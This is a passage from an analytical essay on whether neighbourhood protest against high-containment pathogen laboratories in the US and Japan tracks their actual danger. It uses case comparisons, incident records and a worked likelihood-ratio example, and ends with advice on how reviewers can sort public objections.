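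Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, interviewed the farmers and found that they had knowledge the scientists lacked. Researchers had fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers told them that hill sheep used to roaming freely would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results, and the researchers eventually abandoned the experiment. The farmers knew about sheep, weather and land rather than soil chemistry, and this mattered because the official advice relied on assumptions about how sheep, weather and land behaved.

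Neighbours of a sealed laboratory have no comparable knowledge of what happens inside, because they do not handle the animals or see the equipment. The laboratory's technicians and maintenance staff have the closest equivalent to the farmers' knowledge, but they rarely appear at public hearings.

Neighbours do know about the surroundings. In Hamilton they told Tucknott that:

- the local hospital had no isolation rooms, even for tuberculosis;
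- an infected worker would travel to a hospital in Missoula by ordinary ambulance, on a highway known for accidents;
- the laboratory stood beside a river, on a flood plain;
- only a chain-link fence protected the site.

Each of these claims is easy to check, and the first two are relevant to what would happen after an infection. Engineers designing a building may well overlook them. But the claims give little information about how often an infection would occur, which was the most uncertain number in the Boston assessment.

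Local stories are less reliable. Six of Tucknott's ten interviewees mentioned rumours that the laboratory had caused illnesses, and one said that children who had played near it later developed cancer. The interviewees did not necessarily believe these stories, but they blamed the laboratory's secrecy for them. A study could test the cancer claim, but until someone does one, the claim is much weaker evidence than the missing isolation rooms.

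In an older dispute in Hamilton, residents knew the hazard from experience. In the 1920s more than 400 people opposed the town's first laboratory because they feared that ticks carrying spotted fever would escape. The disease was common in the valley, and five researchers had died of it in 16 years. The builders put a small moat around the building to stop the ticks, which reportedly calmed the neighbours, though there is no record of whether it stopped any.

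### Organisation, and how to read silence

People can have all these reasons to object and still not do so, because a campaign needs members, leaders and allies. The best evidence on laboratories comes from Beamish's *Community at Risk*, which compares three places whose universities applied for a national biocontainment laboratory in 2003. His five years of research included 100 long interviews and 135 telephone surveys. He also counted articles about the plans in the local newspapers of all seven applicants during the year before the award.

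| Newspaper | Articles |
|---|---|
| Davis Enterprise, California | 237 |
| Galveston Daily Democrat, Texas | 25 |
| Boston Globe | 21 |
| Portland Oregonian | 20 |
| Albany Times Union | 5 |
| Baltimore Sun | 3 |
| Chicago Tribune | 2 |

Davis accounts for about three quarters of the total. Part of the gap may reflect the difference between a small-town paper and a big-city one, but most of the Davis articles opposed the plan. Galveston had slightly more coverage than Boston but no movement against its laboratory. Boston's main campaign started only after the award.

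Beamish concluded that local political history explained most of the variation. People in Davis had a tradition of defending local control. Roxbury's residents had lived through segregation and neglect by the city, and saw the laboratory as one more injustice. In Galveston, people who took part in public life tended to trust their leaders and welcomed the project as progress. The universities had presented their plans in very similar ways, so their publicity could not explain the difference.

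That finding should lower expectations of what better publicity can achieve. Rascon and colleagues recommend instead that researchers and residents, especially marginalised residents, discuss risks together. This might work better than publicity, but it would have to overcome grievances that began long before the laboratory.

Beamish treats the three cases as something like a natural experiment, with the same project in three places. The cases are only partly comparable, because a laboratory's danger depends on its surroundings as well as its design. He also chose the places partly because they differed, and he could not interview many of the university administrators in Boston and Davis. His comparison is strong evidence that politics shapes protest, but weaker evidence that the hazard has no influence.

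Outside groups can make local opposition look larger than it is. Resnik describes a plan to release genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys to reduce the insects that carry dengue. Early polls found that most local people supported the trial. After environmental groups campaigned against it, 165,000 people signed a petition, far more than lived in the area, so the signatures did not measure local opinion. A later vote gave better evidence of what the neighbours thought: Key Haven, the proposed site, rejected the trial, though the wider county approved it. The company went to places without strong opposition.

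The company's move was a reasonable way to respect local opinion, but it also shows how protest can push a project towards people less able to resist. Daniel Aldrich, an American political scientist, found this pattern in Japan on a much larger scale. In *Site Fights* (2008) he compared places that received nuclear power plants, dams and airports with other possible locations. Officials had tended to choose places where civic groups, such as fishermen's cooperatives, were weak or in decline. When they met strong resistance, they turned to tools such as subsidies and publicity campaigns.

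Japan's level-4 laboratories fit Aldrich's pattern less well. Residents of Musashimurayama held up level-4 work for decades, and Nagasaki's neighbourhood associations were organised enough to petition the city council. A university that wants a laboratory beside its own hospital has far less choice of location than a power company. The American livestock laboratory is closer to Aldrich's cases, because officials compared sites across the country and counted community acceptance in a site's favour.

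If sponsors prefer places that cannot organise, silence loses most of its value as evidence. In the earlier illustration, silence followed 10 percent of dangerous proposals and 20 percent of safe ones, and so halved the odds of danger. Now suppose that three quarters of proposals go to towns that never protest, whatever the danger, and that the remaining towns behave as before. The chance of silence becomes

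0.75 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.775 for a dangerous proposal, and

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80 for a safe one.

The ratio is about 0.97, so silence would lower the odds of danger by only 3 percent.

Silence after a dispute is also hard to interpret. Opponents of the Hamilton laboratory settled with NIH in September 2004 in return for safety concessions, and some then stopped campaigning. Tucknott called this resignation, and the interviews support that description. One woman said some of them "just threw in the towel". Another said her views had not changed, only her attitude to something she could no longer prevent.

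## Whether local opposition tracks danger: the cases compared

Of the laboratories in well-documented disputes, Boston's met the fiercest opposition, but Fort Detrick has the longest list of known containment failures. This is evidence against the idea that protest tracks danger, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only two laboratories. Comparing six places is a slightly better test.

| Place | Local opposition | Outside reviewers on the risk studies | Containment failures on record | Infections outside |
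|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Very strong: state and federal lawsuits, proposed city bans | National experts called the 2007 draft unsound and its 2011 successor closer to sound | Torn gloves and suits at level 4 | None known |
| Musashimurayama | Strong: no level-4 viruses for 38 years | No review of the risk known; a ministry panel faulted the consultation | None known | None known |
| Nagasaki | Strong among neighbourhood leaders, who failed to stop the project | A government-appointed committee checks the safety measures | No level-4 viruses yet | Not applicable |
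| Hamilton | Moderate: lawsuits by local groups | No review known | Several possible exposures of staff | None known |
| Frederick | Moderate: critical officials, editors and speakers at hearings | National experts faulted the hazard analysis but trusted the safeguards | Waste-water spill, suspension, cut suit | None known |
| Manhattan, Kansas | Weak: one small group, while state leaders lobbied for the laboratory | Three critical reviews by Congress's auditors and national experts | Most dangerous work not yet begun | Not applicable |

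Of the six laboratories, only those in Boston, Musashimurayama, Hamilton and Frederick have worked with level-4 agents. Even if opposition had nothing to do with safety, the most opposed of four laboratories would have the worst safety record one time in four by chance, and the rankings by opposition and by safety record would match completely one time in 24. The rankings do not match here, but four laboratories are too few to settle the question either way.

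The column on reviewers is more informative. National experts found serious faults in the risk studies for a city that fought its laboratory, a city that was divided and a town that welcomed its laboratory. Poor assessments therefore seem to be common whether or not the neighbours object. But the experts were called in partly because of controversy or pressure from Congress, so these three studies may be worse than most.

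Birmingham, Beijing, Pirbright and Lanzhou had known escapes but have no record of earlier protest. They do not belong in the table, because they are known only for their escapes. Nobody has done a fair test, which would mean counting how many of the world's high-containment laboratories, including the thousands at level 3, met protest and how many later had an escape.

### Why the records are hard to compare

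When opposition succeeds, there is no laboratory to observe. Davis and Butner lost their bids, so nobody can know how a laboratory in either place would have performed. If campaigns succeed most often against the worst sites, looking only at the laboratories that were built will make opposition seem a less accurate sign of danger than it was.

The strength of opposition is also hard to rank, even within one town. Mary Wulff, of the Coalition for a Safe Lab in Hamilton, told PBS's *Researching Deadly Pathogens in Hamilton, Montana* that residents "pretty much go along with what the government says". But not everyone who accepted the laboratory was simply deferring to the government. Chuck Stranahan, whose fishing shop was a few blocks from the site, thought the risk worth taking and compared the laboratory to a prison, which some town has to accept. Two decades later, KFF Health News' *Federal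 Cuts Ripple Through a Bioscience Hub in Rural Montana* describes scientists who take off their work badges when they leave the campus, although many residents are proud of the research. In April 2025, hundreds of people in the town joined a protest in support of federal employees.

People also watch contested laboratories more closely. Boston University's public list of incident reports includes 39 quarterly reports, from the start of 2012 to September 2021, that cover only the contested laboratory. Reports for the whole university begin after that, so anyone counting accidents from the earlier reports would find them only in the building that residents had fought. If a watched laboratory publishes nine of its ten accidents, and an unwatched one publishes three of its 20, the safer laboratory will appear three times as dangerous.

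Reporting practice can also change within one building. In June 2023 a suit glove tore at level 4 during a post-mortem on a monkey, but the inner gloves were intact. Boston University's *BU Incident Report Summary Q2 2023* (2023) says the university did not have to report the event to any agency. In May 2025 the university did report a torn suit glove to the city, though it judged that the tear had exposed nobody. A rise in reports to the city could therefore reflect a new rule or a more cautious safety officer.

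Hamilton's accidents became public in similar ways. While the level-4 building was unfinished, a leaking bottle seal exposed a researcher to the bacterium that causes Q fever, according to High Country News' *Biohazard lab takes shape*. Larry Campbell, of the local group Friends of the Bitterroot, conceded that the safety measures had worked. In November 2025 a monkey bit through a worker's protective gear and may have passed on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, and in February 2026 a hole in a glove may have exposed someone to the same virus. Mountain Journal quotes NIH as saying that nothing had escaped from the laboratory and the public was never at risk. Accidents like these probably happen at most such laboratories, including those that no local group follows.

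Opposition can make a laboratory safer. Boston now requires checks on pathogen strains and on sick workers, and Nagasaki's university must publish its staff's hours and mishaps. If rules like these prevent an infection, the laboratory's clean record will make the residents' fears seem unfounded. Not every precaution came from protest, however. The Boston laboratory requires two researchers to be present for any level-3 or level-4 work. NIH cited this rule to answer doubts about human error, but it is an ordinary precaution that a sponsor might adopt anyway.

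### What became of the opponents' claims

Six claims came up repeatedly, mostly in Boston, and it is possible to say what independent bodies made of each.

| Claim | Result | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| The impact report left out a contagious agent | Upheld | State courts in 2006 and 2007; the NRC criticised the choice of agents in the next study |
| The impact report left out other sites | Upheld | State courts in 2006 and 2007 |
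| Officials and sponsors told the public too little, too late | Upheld on lateness; deliberate concealment rejected | Boston's health department, a Japanese ministry panel, the Massachusetts environment secretary |
| Crowded public transport would spread an infection further | Untested; rejected as a reason to stop funding | The NRC raised the question in 2007; a federal judge accepted in 2013 that nobody could yet measure the effect |
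| Ebola is the chief danger to the city | Rejected | The NRC in 2007 and NIH's analysts in 2012 |
| The laboratory would work on weapons | Untested | The university denied it, and no independent body is known to have investigated |

The complaints about the missing agent and sites concerned the contents of a document, so reading it settled them. Robert Golledge, the Massachusetts environment secretary, issued the *Certificate of the Secretary of Environmental Affairs Following Remand* about a month after the first ruling. It set out what a supplementary report had to cover.

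The opponents did much worse once NIH had written a better assessment. In 2013 Saris rejected their case under all ten headings she considered. In one argument, the residents wrongly said that NIH had failed to discuss well-known losses of pathogens, including 9,220 vials at Fort Detrick that were not listed in the inventory. She found a thorough 70-page appendix on laboratory incidents, and NIH's written explanation that the vials were old working stock, some from the Korean War era, that nobody had entered in the database.

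The judge's other rejections of the residents' arguments are weaker evidence that the residents were wrong, because the law she applied guards against "uninformed – rather than unwise" decisions. For example, she accepted NIH's treatment of human error because the agency had considered the problem, although the NRC committee shared the residents' doubts.

Kittredge reported that some critics accused the authorities of holding back news of the tularemia cases. Spina reported that the state's environment secretary found no concealment and said a laboratory infection did not by itself make the project's environmental consequences much worse. That does not answer the complaint that the news came late, which would apply to any disease.

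NIH's analysts accepted that an infected laboratory worker could infect others on public transport, as residents claimed, since they listed fellow passengers among the worker's social contacts, the group they put at greatest risk. Measuring the size of the effect could still prove the residents' claim right or wrong.

**Ebola.** Experts rejected this claim because Ebola spreads poorly between people. They had no evidence that level-4 staff are infected less often than level-3 staff. A survey that NIH used found one clinical infection and four without symptoms in 3.2 million working hours at three level-3 laboratories, or about 1.6 per million hours. At that rate, the 700,000 hours worked at level 4 would produce 1.1 infections on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. The absence of infections at level 4 is therefore consistent with staff there facing the same risk as at level 3.

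The claim that the laboratory would work on weapons came in a strong and a weak form. Boston University's *Expert Panel Hears Biosafety Lab Concerns* reports the strong form: some opponents at a 2008 hearing feared that staff would devise biological weapons, which the university's spokespeople had repeatedly denied. David Ozonoff, a public health professor at the university, gave the weak form when he told the Los Angeles Times that the goal was "to do research on biological weapons, even if it's defensive". This is close to what the sponsors said, since their purpose included defence against agents that terrorists might use.

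In *NEIDL Research Transparency*, Benjamin describes the university president's decision never to do classified research or accept limits on publication. This promise cannot prove that there is no secret project, but the city could have its inspectors check if it had reason to.

Residents were most often right about things they could check by reading a report or noting a date, and least often right about how particular viruses behave. Courts and expert panels mostly examined claims that someone had the money or skill to press, so the sample is not fully representative. Still, the pattern suggests reviewers should treat different kinds of objection differently.

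### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of a sign with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sign appears when something is wrong than when it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if something is wrong) / P(sign, if nothing is wrong).

A ratio of one means that the sign is useless. To use the ratio, one starts with the odds that something is wrong before seeing the sign, and multiplies:

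odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 percent of proposed laboratories are unsafe, and that local opposition appears at 80 percent of unsafe ones and 60 percent of safe ones. Of 1,000 proposed laboratories, 50 would be unsafe, and 40 of these would meet opposition. Of the 950 safe ones, 570 would also meet it. So 40 of the 610 opposed laboratories would be unsafe, or about 6.6 percent, compared with 5 percent of all proposed laboratories.

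A specific complaint can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 percent of risk assessments are defective. Suppose also that residents make a particular complaint, such as that the assessment considered no contagious agent, about 50 percent of defective assessments and 5 percent of sound ones, a ratio of ten. Among 100 assessments, residents would complain about ten of the 20 defective ones and four of the 80 sound ones, so ten of the 14 complaints, or about 71 percent, would be justified.

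A complaint can be very good evidence that a laboratory's assessment is defective but weak evidence that the laboratory is unsafe, because a defective assessment can describe a safe laboratory. Suppose that 9 percent of laboratories with defective assessments are unsafe, compared with 4 percent of those with sound ones, so that the overall share is still 5 percent. The complaint then raises the chance that the laboratory is unsafe from 5 percent to only about 7.6 percent.

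All these percentages are made up, and the share of defective assessments may be much too low. If it were 60 percent, which is not absurd given the reviews for Boston, Frederick and Kansas, the same complaint would raise it to about 94 percent. The result also depends on the 5 percent. A group that makes every possible complaint about every laboratory, as Frederick's residents came close to doing, will complain as often about sound assessments as about defective ones, so the ratio of the two rates falls towards one.

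A reviewer also cannot multiply the odds of danger by ten for every letter received. Fifty letters that copy one complaint from a campaign website are almost no more evidence than the first. Several people who reach the same complaint separately add more, but still less than a factor of ten each, because they have usually read the same documents.

The ratio helps reviewers decide which complaints to check first, and how seriously to take those that outsiders cannot check. A reviewer who can check a complaint directly no longer needs it.

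### When each public was told, and what it changed

Residents can improve a safety assessment only if they hear of the project while someone can still alter it.

| Place | When residents heard | What they could do | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2002, through an anonymous call to an organiser | Comment, sue, lobby the city council | A new federal risk assessment; they also gave the city a reason to write its inspection rules |
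| Hamilton | Before approval, though opponents thought the outcome already settled | Comment and sue | A year's delay and better information |
| Musashimurayama | By 1981, when the building was finished | Press the mayor, whose agreement the ministry wanted | Decades of delay, limits on research and a promise to study a move |
| Nagasaki | By 2015, before the government backed the project | Petition, and question staff at the liaison council | Published records of experiments, loudspeakers and a disaster plan |
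| Frederick | During the impact study, which the Army finished in 2006 | Comment, and appeal to Congress | An expert review and an advisory committee |
| Manhattan, Kansas | At the latest in 2008, two years after the contest for the site opened | Comment, or write to the organisations that backed the bid | Nothing on record |

Residents did not get a laboratory moved in any of the six cases after its sponsor had chosen a site. They came closest in Musashimurayama, where the government promised a move that it has not yet made. Opponents had more influence on location while sponsors were still choosing among applicants, as in Butner. But most formal consultation takes place after the choice, when residents can win conditions but rarely a different site.

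Boston's consultation also improved only after the residents had sued. Saris wrote that NIH prepared its first impact statement "with little public input". For the later assessment, the expert panel held seven public meetings, four of them in Boston. Three of the Boston meetings started at 6:30 in the evening, when working people could come, and NIH had the flyers translated into Spanish. The public had 67 days to comment on the draft, and the comments and NIH's answers fill 682 pages. By then the building had stood for years, so the fuller consultation could affect little beyond the conditions for its use.

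Opponents in Hamilton gained less than their effort might suggest. According to High Country News, their lawsuits delayed the start of construction by a year but won only an agreement to keep the public better informed about research and accidents. Tucknott's interviewees also described safety concessions. Either way, the agreement affects what the town would be told after an accident more than how likely an accident is. Much the same is true in Nagasaki.

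Musashimurayama's residents had the greatest effect on actual exposure, even without a legal veto, because the health ministry wanted local agreement. In the United States, sponsors needed permits and a defensible impact report, so a lawsuit worked better than persuasion.

### Protest as a warning: the arguments

The best argument for treating opposition as a warning is that sponsors repeatedly underestimated the risks of their laboratories and were slow to correct themselves. The studies for Boston, Fort Detrick and Kansas all had faults that made the danger look smaller. In Boston and Frederick, local pressure brought in the outside experts who found these faults.

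Sponsors' confidence also did not depend much on the quality of the evidence. In 2008, after the NRC had called NIH's draft analysis unsound, NIH announced its panel of experts, and its director, Elias Zerhouni, said that "all of the analyses conducted to date" indicated extremely low risks. Those analyses included the one the NRC had just rejected. The public learns little from a sponsor who would say the same thing whether a study was good or bad, so someone else has to look for the faults.

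A review is also cheap compared with the harm it could prevent. The NRC put the cost of a foot-and-mouth outbreak from the Kansas laboratory at $9 billion to $50 billion, so a review that lowered the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point would save $9 million to $50 million on average. Even a weak sign of danger could therefore justify another review, if that review leads to changes.

The first argument against treating local opposition as a sign of danger is that protest matches danger poorly. Beamish found that protest depends largely on a town's political history, and there was little of it in Kansas, where the experts' warnings were gravest. If regulators spent their effort where people protested most, they would neglect industrial vaccine plants and towns where few people protest.

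Opposition can also do harm. Residents' fear of Ebola helped steer NIH's 2007 study towards the wrong agents, and the long delay in Japan left too few people with practice in level-4 work. Justice Cordy worried in 2007 about stretching an environmental law to cover every understandable concern of the laboratory's neighbours, "even those more properly addressed elsewhere".

These objections are convincing reasons not to measure danger by the size of a protest, but much weaker reasons to ignore what the protesters say. Because protests do not reliably target the most dangerous laboratories, sponsors have reason to commission an independent review of every high-containment laboratory, including those that nobody opposes. Public objections could then help to decide what the reviewers examine, rather than whether a review takes place.

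### How a reviewer could sort objections

A reviewer with several hundred comments could begin by merging duplicates and ignoring the number of signatures. The next step is to identify what kind of evidence would settle each objection.

Claims that a report omits something are the quickest to settle, because the reviewer only has to check the report. If the omission is real, the sponsor should add the missing material or explain why it would not change the result. A reviewer would have rejected the residents' complaint about the 9,220 vials and upheld their complaint about a contagious agent.

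A reviewer should check numerical claims by redoing the calculation. In the 2004 report the sponsors wrote that more than 6,000 containers would have to fall at once, with every filter missing, before anyone inhaled a single anthrax spore. Their own estimate of 0.0024 spores from one container implies about 420 containers. The danger is tiny on either figure, but a reviewer who found the mismatch would have a reason to check the rest of the arithmetic. For an uncertain input, such as how many needlesticks staff fail to report, the reviewer should try a less favourable value and see whether the conclusion still holds. Boston University's *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks* reports that in 2010 the NRC criticised NIH's contractors for using expert opinion in place of missing data on the 13 pathogens, a fault that few residents could have found.

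Checking claims about the surroundings, such as the warnings in Hamilton about the local hospital and the road to Missoula, takes a visit or a telephone call. When a monkey bit a laboratory worker there in 2025, the worker was flown out, which suggests that someone had planned for these problems, but not that they did so because of the residents' warnings.

Assessing objections about an institution's honesty or competence requires its records. A reviewer could compare the date of each past accident with the dates when staff, regulators and the public learned of it, and ask to see training records and inspection reports. Confidential interviews with technicians and maintenance workers would also help. Benjamin's account of the Boston laboratory mentions a policy that lets staff opt out of work and tells them how to report safety or behavioural concerns. It would be useful to know how often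 staff have used it.

Engineers cannot settle the remaining complaints, which concern fairness, military purposes or the need for the laboratory, so a reviewer should send them to the elected body accountable for the choice of site. In Boston, 51 percent of the census tracts within ten kilometres of the site had a larger minority population than the national average, compared with 22 percent around Tyngsborough and none around Peterborough. NIH's finding that an accident was very unlikely gives those neighbourhoods some reassurance, but it does not address whether they should have been asked to accept another laboratory.

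A reviewer should also look for hazards that nobody has raised. The trouble came from old waste tanks at Fort Detrick, leaking pipes at Pirbright and, in Beijing, a virus that staff wrongly believed they had killed. Few neighbours would think to ask about any of these, so a lack of public comments about them is not evidence that they are under control.
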